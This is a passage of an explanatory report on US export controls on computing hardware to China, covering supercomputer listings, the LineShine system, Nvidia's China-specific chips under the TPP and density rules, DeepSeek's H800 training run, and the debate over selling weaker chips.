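The Register expected the ban to slow China's supercomputers slightly at most, because a shell company could buy Xeons on the open market and Beijing would spend more on its own processors. It also cited Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, who had argued inside the agency against the MTOPS limits. He had wanted an advantage over other countries' computers, but thought the limits were hurting the American industry that the agency depended on.

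### What China had already begun

NUDT replaced the Xeon Phis with an accelerator of its own design, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine became Tianhe-2A. The refusal clearly changed what China built, because the plan had been to buy from Intel. But it may not be why NUDT developed the Matrix-2000, since NUDT may have started designing the chip earlier as insurance.

The refusal explains much less about the Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place in 2016 with Chinese processors. The machine belonged to the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, which was not among the institutions listed in 2015. It also reached the top of the TOP500 less than two years after Commerce's letter to Intel, and it would have been very hard to develop a new processor and build 40,960 working nodes from scratch in that time. Work on the hardware of LineShine, China's current leader, started in 2023, and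 the machine reached the TOP500 in 2026.

China also had its own reasons to stop buying American processors. In March 2015, before the refusal became public, the trade journalist Timothy Prickett Morgan wrote that governments in China did not want chips controlled by foreign vendors, for the same reason that the US government was nervous about Huawei's equipment. The Register noted that the Chinese government was already investing heavily in processors. The refusal probably strengthened an existing policy.

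TaihuLight's peak was 125.4 petaflops, 14 per cent more than the upgraded Tianhe-2 would have had, and it reached 93 petaflops on HPL, the Linpack test. In peak speed, the refusal set China back about a year, or perhaps not at all if the Intel upgrade would have run late. But TaihuLight had little memory for its processing power, with only 32 GB for the 260 cores in each node. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 list, puts its speed on HPCG, the test with irregular memory traffic, at 0.371 petaflops, or 0.3 per cent of its peak.

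### The listings of 2019 and 2021

In 2019 the United States extended its export controls from the owners of supercomputers to the companies that made them. *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, names Sugon, a manufacturer; three related chip companies, including Higon; and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security also listed four aliases that NUDT had used since 2015. It described Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers.

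In April 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added seven more Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Four were supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three were the chip designers Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and a Shanghai design centre also known as Shenwei Micro. According to the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), all seven had bought American items for work that supported China's armed forces or its weapons programmes. This time the bureau applied a presumption of denial to licence applications. In a US Department of Commerce statement (2021), Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that supercomputers were vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons".

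Listing the chip designers could do a different kind of damage from refusing Xeons. A centre without Xeons can look for another processor, but a processor designer needs software to lay out circuits and a factory to make the chips, and American companies supply much of that software and the factories' equipment. Since October 2022, a separate end-use rule has also covered parts bound for any Chinese supercomputer, whoever owns it.

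The listing of Higon (also spelled Hygon) had less effect than one might expect on users who already had the company's chips. Seven years later, scientists were still running large simulations on ORISE, a Chinese machine with a peak of 200 petaflops. Each of its 7,086 nodes has one processor and four accelerators from Hygon. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating the steel of nuclear reactor vessels, compares the accelerators to AMD's MI60.

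### The machines China kept off the list

After the listings, China largely stopped reporting its fastest computers, though sources disagree about when. Peddie's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* puts the last submissions in 2019, while Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the change at around 2021. The Express Tribune (2026) called LineShine the country's first listing in three years. These sources may be counting different things, since a country can withhold its best machines and still submit small ones.

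Two of the missing machines are OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, which NUDT built. Both appeared in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for large scientific calculations, but never on the TOP500 list. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results to the list, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention.

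Published research that used the machines is decent evidence that they exist, but weaker evidence of how fast they are. A paper reports the speed of one program on part of a machine, while HPL requires a standard calculation, so its results can be compared. "Exascale" can also refer to speeds in different number formats. A machine from the Chinese company Tecorigin has a peak of 1.31 exaflops, but that is in 16-bit arithmetic and with only 512 nodes, and it would not count as exascale on the TOP500 list.

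The same doubt applies to the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, or CNIS. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper on training AI models to predict how atoms behave, reports runs on two exascale machines, CNIS and LineShine. CNIS has 5,632 nodes, so each would need to run at about 178 teraflops for the machine to reach a 64-bit exaflop. A node of the American supercomputer Frontier peaks at 214 teraflops, so the claim is credible if the accelerators in CNIS are nearly as good as Frontier's.

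If OceanLight or Tianhe-3 passed an exaflop when outsiders think they did, the refusals delayed China little or not at all in building the largest machines. The refusals did leave people outside China without a reliable count of its supercomputers.

### LineShine

China returned to first place in the TOP500 in June 2026 with LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, and kept the position in November. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). The Guangzhou centre is the one that lost its Intel upgrade. TOP500 lists LineShine's manufacturer as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, a name that has been on the Entity List since 2021 as an alias of the Shenzhen centre.

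Four of the five listed exascale machines get most of their speed from accelerators, but LineShine has none. Each of its 22,680 nodes has two LX2 processors, each with 304 cores that use the instruction set of the British company Arm. Every core contains a unit for matrix arithmetic. With one instruction, this unit multiplies each number in a column of eight 64-bit numbers by each number in a row of eight, and adds the 64 products to running totals. The 64 multiplications and 64 additions make 128 operations per core per cycle, which gives the machine its peak of 2.736 exaflops.

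The core's other arithmetic unit, which handles plain rows of numbers, does only about a quarter as much, according to *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper from users of a pilot system with the same processors. A program whose work cannot be expressed as matrix multiplication can therefore reach at most roughly 0.7 exaflops on LineShine. HPL consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, which helps to explain how LineShine beat El Capitan. El Capitan has the higher peak, 2.821 exaflops, but reached only 64 per cent of that on HPL, while LineShine reached 80 per cent of its own peak.

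According to the entry, LineShine solved a system of 37.6 million equations in the HPL test. By the HPL formula, that requires about 3.6 × 10²² operations, which would take four and a half hours at the measured speed. The coefficients filled about 11 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory.

TaihuLight's weakness was its memory, which LineShine's designers partly fixed. Each LX2 has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that sit beside the processor and deliver about 4 terabytes a second, plus 256 GB of slower memory. LineShine is 24 times as fast as TaihuLight on HPL but 59 times as fast on HPCG. Because the fast memory is small, programmers must still keep moving the right data into it to reach this speed.

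LineShine's interconnect, LingQi, is also Chinese. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a simulation of a whole human brain on LineShine, reports tests in which a message took about a microsecond to cross one hop of the network and two nodes exchanged up to 381 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Refusing to sell American network equipment to a Chinese centre would therefore have done less damage than it might have in 2015.

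LineShine also runs real programs. A simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, on a grid with cells one kilometre across, advances about one simulated year per day. A brain simulation ran at 24.4 petaflops on 18,432 nodes, about 1 per cent of their 64-bit peak. That percentage is normal for irregular work and close to LineShine's result on the HPCG benchmark. The teams that ran the programs reported these figures themselves, though Dongarra counted six of their submissions among the finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize and its climate counterpart.

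### Energy per calculation

LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts during its HPL run, and El Capitan drew 29.7. LineShine did more work, so energy per operation is the fair comparison. The speeds and power figures in the table come from TOP500 (2026) and, for TaihuLight, from Dongarra's report. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Machine | HPL, petaflops | Power, megawatts | Gigaflops per watt | Picojoules per operation |
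|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight (China) | 93 | 15.3 | 6.1 | 165 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 68 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 38 |
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 19.2 |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 18.2 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16.4 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1,000 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 15.8 |

LineShine uses 17 per cent more energy per operation than El Capitan and half as much as Aurora, an American machine with Intel accelerators. LineShine's power figure is slightly uncertain because, according to TOP500, it is a Level 1 measurement. This is the least strict kind and lets an owner measure part of a machine and scale up the result.

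At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would have needed about 36 megawatts for the same speed. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 6 megawatts would cost about $5.4 million a year, which would be a burden for a university but would not stop a national programme. Harold (2026) wrote in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* that China had won with scale and electricity, not efficiency. That is true of the comparison with El Capitan, but LineShine does more than eight times as much work per watt as TaihuLight did, so Chinese processors had clearly improved a great deal, regardless of who made them.

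### Mixed precision

On HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half El Capitan's speed. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast in mixed precision as on the ordinary HPL test, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan, 11.5 times for Aurora and 8.4 times for Frontier.

The LX2 could not have done much better. Its peak speed is 60.3 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 120.6 in 32-bit and 241.2 in 16-bit, so going from 64 bits to 16 can make it at most four times faster. AI accelerators gain much more speed from shorter numbers because they have extra circuits for them.

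AI uses mixed-precision arithmetic. Assuming that each machine drew as much power as in the ordinary test, El Capitan did about three times as much of this arithmetic per watt as LineShine. For physics, the gap in energy efficiency was 17 per cent.

Harold concluded that export controls had not stopped China from building a supercomputer but had so far stopped it from building an AI supercomputer. The first conclusion holds, at least for 64-bit arithmetic, but LineShine alone is not enough evidence for the second. Lu's team presents the absence of accelerators as a choice, since data no longer has to travel between a processor and a separate accelerator. The team may have had no alternative, but Japan also built Fugaku without accelerators, although it could buy any it wanted, and CNIS and ORISE show that Chinese centres do have accelerators. How well China can do in AI depends on the chips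 it makes for that purpose, which LineShine does not contain.

### Who made the LX2

No official source has named the designer of the LX2 or the factory that made it. Dongarra's report gives the model, manufacturer and manufacturing process as "not stated". It includes the speed and size of the HBM but not its supplier. The supplier matters because LineShine needed about 363,000 stacks, eight per processor.

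The usual guess is that Huawei designed the LX2. Peddie, whose firm analyses the graphics chip market, called it a Huawei processor in May 2026 but gave no evidence. Harold, who writes for the same firm, repeated the attribution in June, so the two count as one source. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 ExaFLOPS LineShine supercomputer* left open the possibility of a joint design or another state-backed developer.

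Some circumstantial evidence points to Huawei. Peddie reported that the first phase of the project used 100 servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) reports that a particle physics program run on LineShine was compiled with BiSheng, Huawei's compiler, and used Huawei's Hyper MPI to pass messages between nodes. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because software written for one Arm processor often runs on another. For the HPL run, the TOP500 entry lists a different compiler and open-source libraries.

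The factory is even harder to identify. Tom's Hardware considered SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, the obvious candidate because Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer, is not allowed to make such chips for Chinese supercomputers, and China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC would then probably have used its best established process, in the 7-nanometre class. Nobody has published an examination of the chip that would confirm the factory or the process.

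It is risky to infer who made a Chinese chip by ruling out the factories that export controls are supposed to close to its designer. In 2025 a social media user claimed to have taken apart Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor. According to reports of the teardown, TSMC made the computing parts on its 5-nanometre process and SMIC made another part. TrendForce's *Huawei's 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) repeated the claim, which is second-hand and unconfirmed. If it is right, a Chinese design can contain silicon from one of those factories.

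LineShine has 45,360 processors with two computing dies each, or about 91,000 dies. That is few enough that a factory discarding most of its output could have made them in a year or two, or they could have come from a stockpile. A Shenzhen official, Li Xiaoli, claimed "complete self-reliance" for the whole system. The evidence for that claim is stronger for the design, network and operating system than for manufacturing.

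### What the refusal achieved

About eleven years after the refusal of the Xeons, a listed organisation had the fastest computer on the TOP500 list, with no known American processors, accelerators or network. The policy failed to deny China high speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which weapons simulations need. It may have delayed particular machines, and it took away a cheap supply of Intel chips, but China was already developing replacements when it began.

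The financial cost is unknown. Neither Dongarra's report nor the TOP500 entry gives a price for LineShine, and Tom's Hardware repeats a report that the developers used no public funds, which is surprising for a national centre. China also paid to develop several families of processors in parallel, at NUDT, Sunway and elsewhere, when a single order from Intel might have been enough. If the government wanted domestic processors anyway, it would have spent much of that money even without the refusal.

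The refusal may also have helped the United States by keeping American companies out of Chinese weapons work, which was one of the aims of the 2015 listing. This benefit does not depend on whether China found substitutes, because it is more about principle than about denying China the technology. But Intel lost its largest supercomputer customer as a result.

China's decision to publish may be as informative as the speed. Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by the disclosure but not by the performance. Secrecy had made sense while Chinese centres depended on suppliers that Washington could cut off. Once the designers believed this dependence had ended, they had little to lose by taking first place, which advertised the result.

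China has a very fast supercomputer but far fewer listed systems than the United States. It had 18 on the November 2026 TOP500 list, which put it seventh, while the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Both counts understate how many supercomputers each country has, because owners choose which machines to submit.

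China's gap in AI computing is harder to discount. LineShine, the world's fastest listed supercomputer, has a peak of about 11 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a peak of about one petaflops in that format, so LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s for AI. A company training a large AI model could need several times that many. By 2022 the United States had started to restrict exports of AI accelerators as well.

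## The 2022 chip limits and the chips designed to stay under them

Most AI developers train their models on accelerators from the American company Nvidia. Chinese developers could buy the same ones until October 2022, when BIS began to require licences for the best of them. The rule limited individual chips, much as the rules of the 1990s had limited individual computers, but it also covered finished computers. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, and BIS then tightened the limits.

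### One rule with two controls

BIS argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and surveil its own citizens. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met both of two conditions (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it was using, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.

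Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, only just fell under the controls, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second. The H100, new in 2022, scored 15,832 and had links of 900 gigabytes a second.

BIS included the links because the chips that train a large model have to exchange intermediate results many times a second. Slow links would leave them waiting for data, like the PCs in a cluster on office Ethernet.

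BIS planned to refuse most license applications and expected to receive about 1,600 more a year. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover them.

The other control was the end-use rule for supercomputers, which covers systems with at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit. Nvidia rates the H100 at a peak of about 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic when it uses its special matrix units, so about 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold. At 32 per cabinet, they would fill 47 cabinets, and the space the definition allows has room for 400. With only the ordinary arithmetic units, the chip's peak is 34 teraflops, and it takes about 2,900 chips to reach the threshold. Both would be small installations by the standards of AI companies.

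BIS expected this rule, which depends on sellers knowing what a buyer is building, to produce only five more licence applications a year.

### The A800 and the H800

Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, Nvidia only needed to get below one of them. It cut the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, cutting its links from 900 to 400, and called the result the H800. An H800 can exchange up to another 128 gigabytes a second with its server's main processor, which is probably why Nvidia did not choose a figure closer to 600.

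Nvidia kept the H800's speed the same in the arithmetic that matters for AI but cut its 64-bit speed to about one teraflops, which made it a poor chip for weapons simulations. A buyer would have needed 100,000 H800s to meet the supercomputer definition in 64-bit arithmetic, but about 3,000 to meet it in 32-bit arithmetic.

Suppose H100s take one second for each step of a training run and spend a tenth of that time exchanging data over these links. On H800s, the exchange takes 2.25 times as long, so the step takes 1.125 seconds, and the buyer can make up for the delay with about an eighth more chips. If the exchange takes three-tenths of the step on H100s, the step takes nearly 40 per cent longer on H800s. Programmers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while they wait for data. The links between servers, which are much slower than the links inside a server, were the same as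 an American buyer's.

Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 for months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rule in October 2023. When companies asked for longer notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers (BIS, 2023).

### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 rule removed the condition on links. It kept the score for arithmetic, which now had the official name of total processing performance, or TPP:

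TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second. Each step counts as two operations. If a chip works in several number formats, the highest score is used.

The H100 does about 494.7 trillion of these steps a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. In 8-bit arithmetic it does twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The H20, which Nvidia designed after the 2023 rule, does 74 trillion steps a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. The H100's TPP is about 6.7 times as high.

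A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to get around. A manufacturer could have split the H100 design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and mounted them side by side in one package. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4, and each of the four smaller chips would have the same density.

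The rule restricted exports to China of chips in two bands, defined by TPP and density. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the thresholds, which BIS kept when it next revised the rule in 2025. The upper band covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 5.92 or more. The lower band covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

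In practice, these limits capped a chip's TPP at 2,400. A chip at that level would need an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to get its density below 1.6, and factories cannot make a single chip much larger than about 850. A chip just under 2,400 still needed a density below 3.2, and therefore an area of about 750 square millimetres or more. Nvidia's H20 has the same 814 square millimetre area as the H100, but most of its matrix arithmetic is disabled, which leaves it with 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance and a density of 2.9.

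The table compares the chips using Nvidia's published specifications. The last column gives the year each chip began to need a licence for export to China.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 |
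| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | from its launch |

BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries. For most of them it presumed approval, unless the buyer's parent company was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

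### Why the H20 was better than its TPP

The H20 had full-speed links to other chips again, because the rule no longer limited them. Its memory bandwidth, which had never been restricted, was higher than the H100's. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from the memory mounted beside it, and for some AI work it matters more than arithmetic speed.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from memory. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, an H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them and an H100 takes 20.9. The arithmetic is only about two operations per parameter, which takes the H20 half a millisecond and the H100 0.07 milliseconds. Because both chips spend nearly all their time reading memory, the H20 answers a single user about a fifth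 faster than the H100.

The H20's advantage disappears when a company serves many people at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once and compute every user's next token together. In this example, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 simultaneous users. Beyond that, its arithmetic takes longer than the H100 takes to read its memory, and with very large groups the H100 gets close to its full 6.7-fold advantage. This ignores the data the chip keeps for each conversation, which adds to the load on memory and favours the H20. The H100 is also much better at processing long questions and at training, which both need more arithmetic per byte read.

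TPP was therefore a reasonable measure of how much the rule set back Chinese training, but it overstated the effect on the use of trained models. Del Sozzo and colleagues also point out that the chip controls did not account for memory size and bandwidth, which are particularly important for AI. A separate 2024 rule restricted sales of the memory chips themselves, but it mainly affected Chinese accelerator manufacturers.

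### DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

The most famous result on a permitted chip came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed about as well as the leading American models of the time in the company's own tests. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s for 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.6 million.

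DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links. Their model is divided into many sections called experts, and each token uses only a few of them, which reduces the arithmetic. The engineers limited the number of servers each token's data could go to and scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800, about 15 per cent, to manage communication between servers. Some of this work would have been necessary on H100s too, so the 15 per cent is not a measure of the export rule's effect on DeepSeek.

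DeepSeek's cluster was also too small to meet the American definition of a supercomputer. Its 2,048 H800s have a combined peak of about 137 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, below the threshold of 200. The end-use control would not have covered it, even if a seller had known what it was for.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure drew intense attention in January 2025, and many people misread it. DeepSeek had said that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure was also based on an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek owned its chips. Its sister company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began.

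Analysts still disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had in total. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s, H100s and H20s. Nvidia responded to claims about H100s by saying that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither company has published records that would settle the question. If the estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek still trained V3 on a modest cluster, but it had a large stock of chips for testing many ideas.

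Later accusations concern Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China for data centres. US officials have claimed that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, trained models on smuggled Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in several published Chinese models, suggesting that these models were trained on Blackwell chips. That evidence does not apply to V3, which came out before Blackwell chips were widely available.

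V3 shows that a skilled team could train a strong model on H800s, which were nearly as good as H100s for this purpose. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, because DeepSeek used chips that the rule had since banned, and its success doesn't show how well it would have done with H20s.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell and orders it had placed with suppliers.

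In July the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were urging companies to buy Chinese chips instead of the H20, and China's internet regulator had called in Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained a hidden means of access, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April.

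### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. It has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory.

The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Under it, BIS would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit it. Memory bandwidth now counted, but the limit was too high to exclude either chip.

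BIS attached conditions to protect American customers and screen Chinese ones. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. The buyer had to screen its own customers, and the application had to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment to check that the chips were as described.

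Because of the test, chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan travel to the United States before they go to China. The US government charges a 25 per cent tariff on them when they enter the country. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share through an import tariff.

BIS still presumed it would refuse sales of these chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. It also required exporters to certify that no end-use control prohibited the sale. Yet a licence for a large enough sale can in effect permit the kind of machine that the end-use control was meant to prevent. By the measure under which 1,500 H100s count as a supercomputer, 10,000 H200s in one building would have a peak of 670 petaflops, nearly seven times the threshold.

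### How many H200s arrived

American licences for Nvidia's H200 chips turned out to be easier to get than Chinese permission. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Chinese officials were telling large companies that they could have limited numbers for training, and wanted them to run the finished models on Chinese processors. By August, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

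By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland, while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes the estimate to two anonymous sources. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

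Deliveries to the mainland through approved channels were probably in the tens of thousands of chips. Washington had approved ten buyers, and even if each had received 10,000 chips, the total would have been 100,000. According to a July report, the most that Beijing might approve was under 200,000.

Nvidia's reported sales look too small to account for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that money had paid for the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server sold for about $300,000 in China, or $37,500 a chip including the rest of the server. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales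 in other quarters or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

Kress also said Nvidia had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. The shortage had made H200 servers much more expensive. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for the same kind of eight-chip server.

### Another chip below the limit

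Chinese companies were also ordering Nvidia's newest unrestricted product, the RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for powerful desktop computers that Nvidia did not design for linking in large numbers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. They wanted the cards mainly for running models, as they had wanted the H20.

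Most of these orders will probably go unfilled. Nvidia reportedly expected to make no more than three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, and Chinese customers had ordered more than six million. One source said buyers might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Nvidia planned to start commercial deliveries in early 2027.

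NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* reports that Chinese buyers had shown little interest in such cut-down chips before because they thought them expensive for their performance. They changed their minds because computing power had become scarce and they no longer expected Washington to let them buy better chips soon.

### The size of the gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how far the limits put Chinese buyers behind. They compared the B300, the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States in 2025, with the best Nvidia chip that each version of the rules would have allowed China to buy. The B300 has a TPP of about 56,000. That is 3.54 times the TPP of the H800, which China could still have bought under the 2022 rule, and 23.6 times that of the H20, the best chip permitted under the rules in force in early 2025. The ratio returned to 3.54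 when the United States approved the H200, which has the same TPP as the H800.

Buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so Del Sozzo and colleagues also compared TPP per dollar. A B300 gave an American buyer 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as an H20 gave a Chinese buyer, and 2.57 times as much as an H200 did. The prices used are uncertain because Nvidia does not publish official ones and large customers negotiate their own.

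The TPP gap also overstates the disadvantage in some kinds of work. The B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for running models, so its lead in training is less than 3.54 times. The estimate leaves out memory, where the H20 was strong. It also assumes nobody smuggles better chips and no company outside the controls makes a comparable one.

Fixed limits have become stricter over time, at least for the most advanced chips. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled about every 17 months, so a buyer held to the same limit ends up twice as far behind after that time. Chips also improved rapidly under the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, but the main problem then was that ordinary computers overtook the limits. The same thing is starting to happen at the bottom of the present range. An Nvidia spokesperson complained that the controls now covered gaming products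 nearly five years old.

### The argument about selling weaker chips

The usual argument for selling is that Chinese companies will buy chips from somebody. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said the restrictions had cut its share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from nearly all to zero, and argued that this helped Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 decision on similar grounds. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), he said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

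Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's software, and moving to another maker's chips takes work. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers to pay for their next design. Del Sozzo and colleagues give a historical reason to doubt that export controls can protect a technological lead. Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, but the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. They think investing in new technology is a better way to stay ahead.

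The case against selling rests on China's shortage of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues report an estimate that Huawei's output of AI chips was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. As long as Chinese factories cannot meet demand, a Chinese company that buys an H200 adds it to whatever Chinese chips it can get. The limit of half of American volume is not very restrictive, since it would let China and Macau take up to a third of the combined shipments of any eligible chip.

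The main dispute is whether American sales replace Chinese chips or add to them. The events of 2026 suggest that, for now, they add to them. The price of H200 servers tripled in a year, and companies ordered millions of desktop cards that they had once thought too expensive. Buyers with enough Chinese chips would not have paid those prices or ordered those cards.

In the longer run, the argument for selling depends on Chinese companies being free to choose Nvidia, but Beijing has restricted that choice. It held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved and, where it could, required Chinese processors for running models. These restrictions protect Chinese chipmakers from the competition that Huang and Kessler wanted, whatever the United States allows. They also hurt China's own AI companies by limiting their access to Nvidia's chips, as the American controls do.

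## Huawei's clusters of weaker chips

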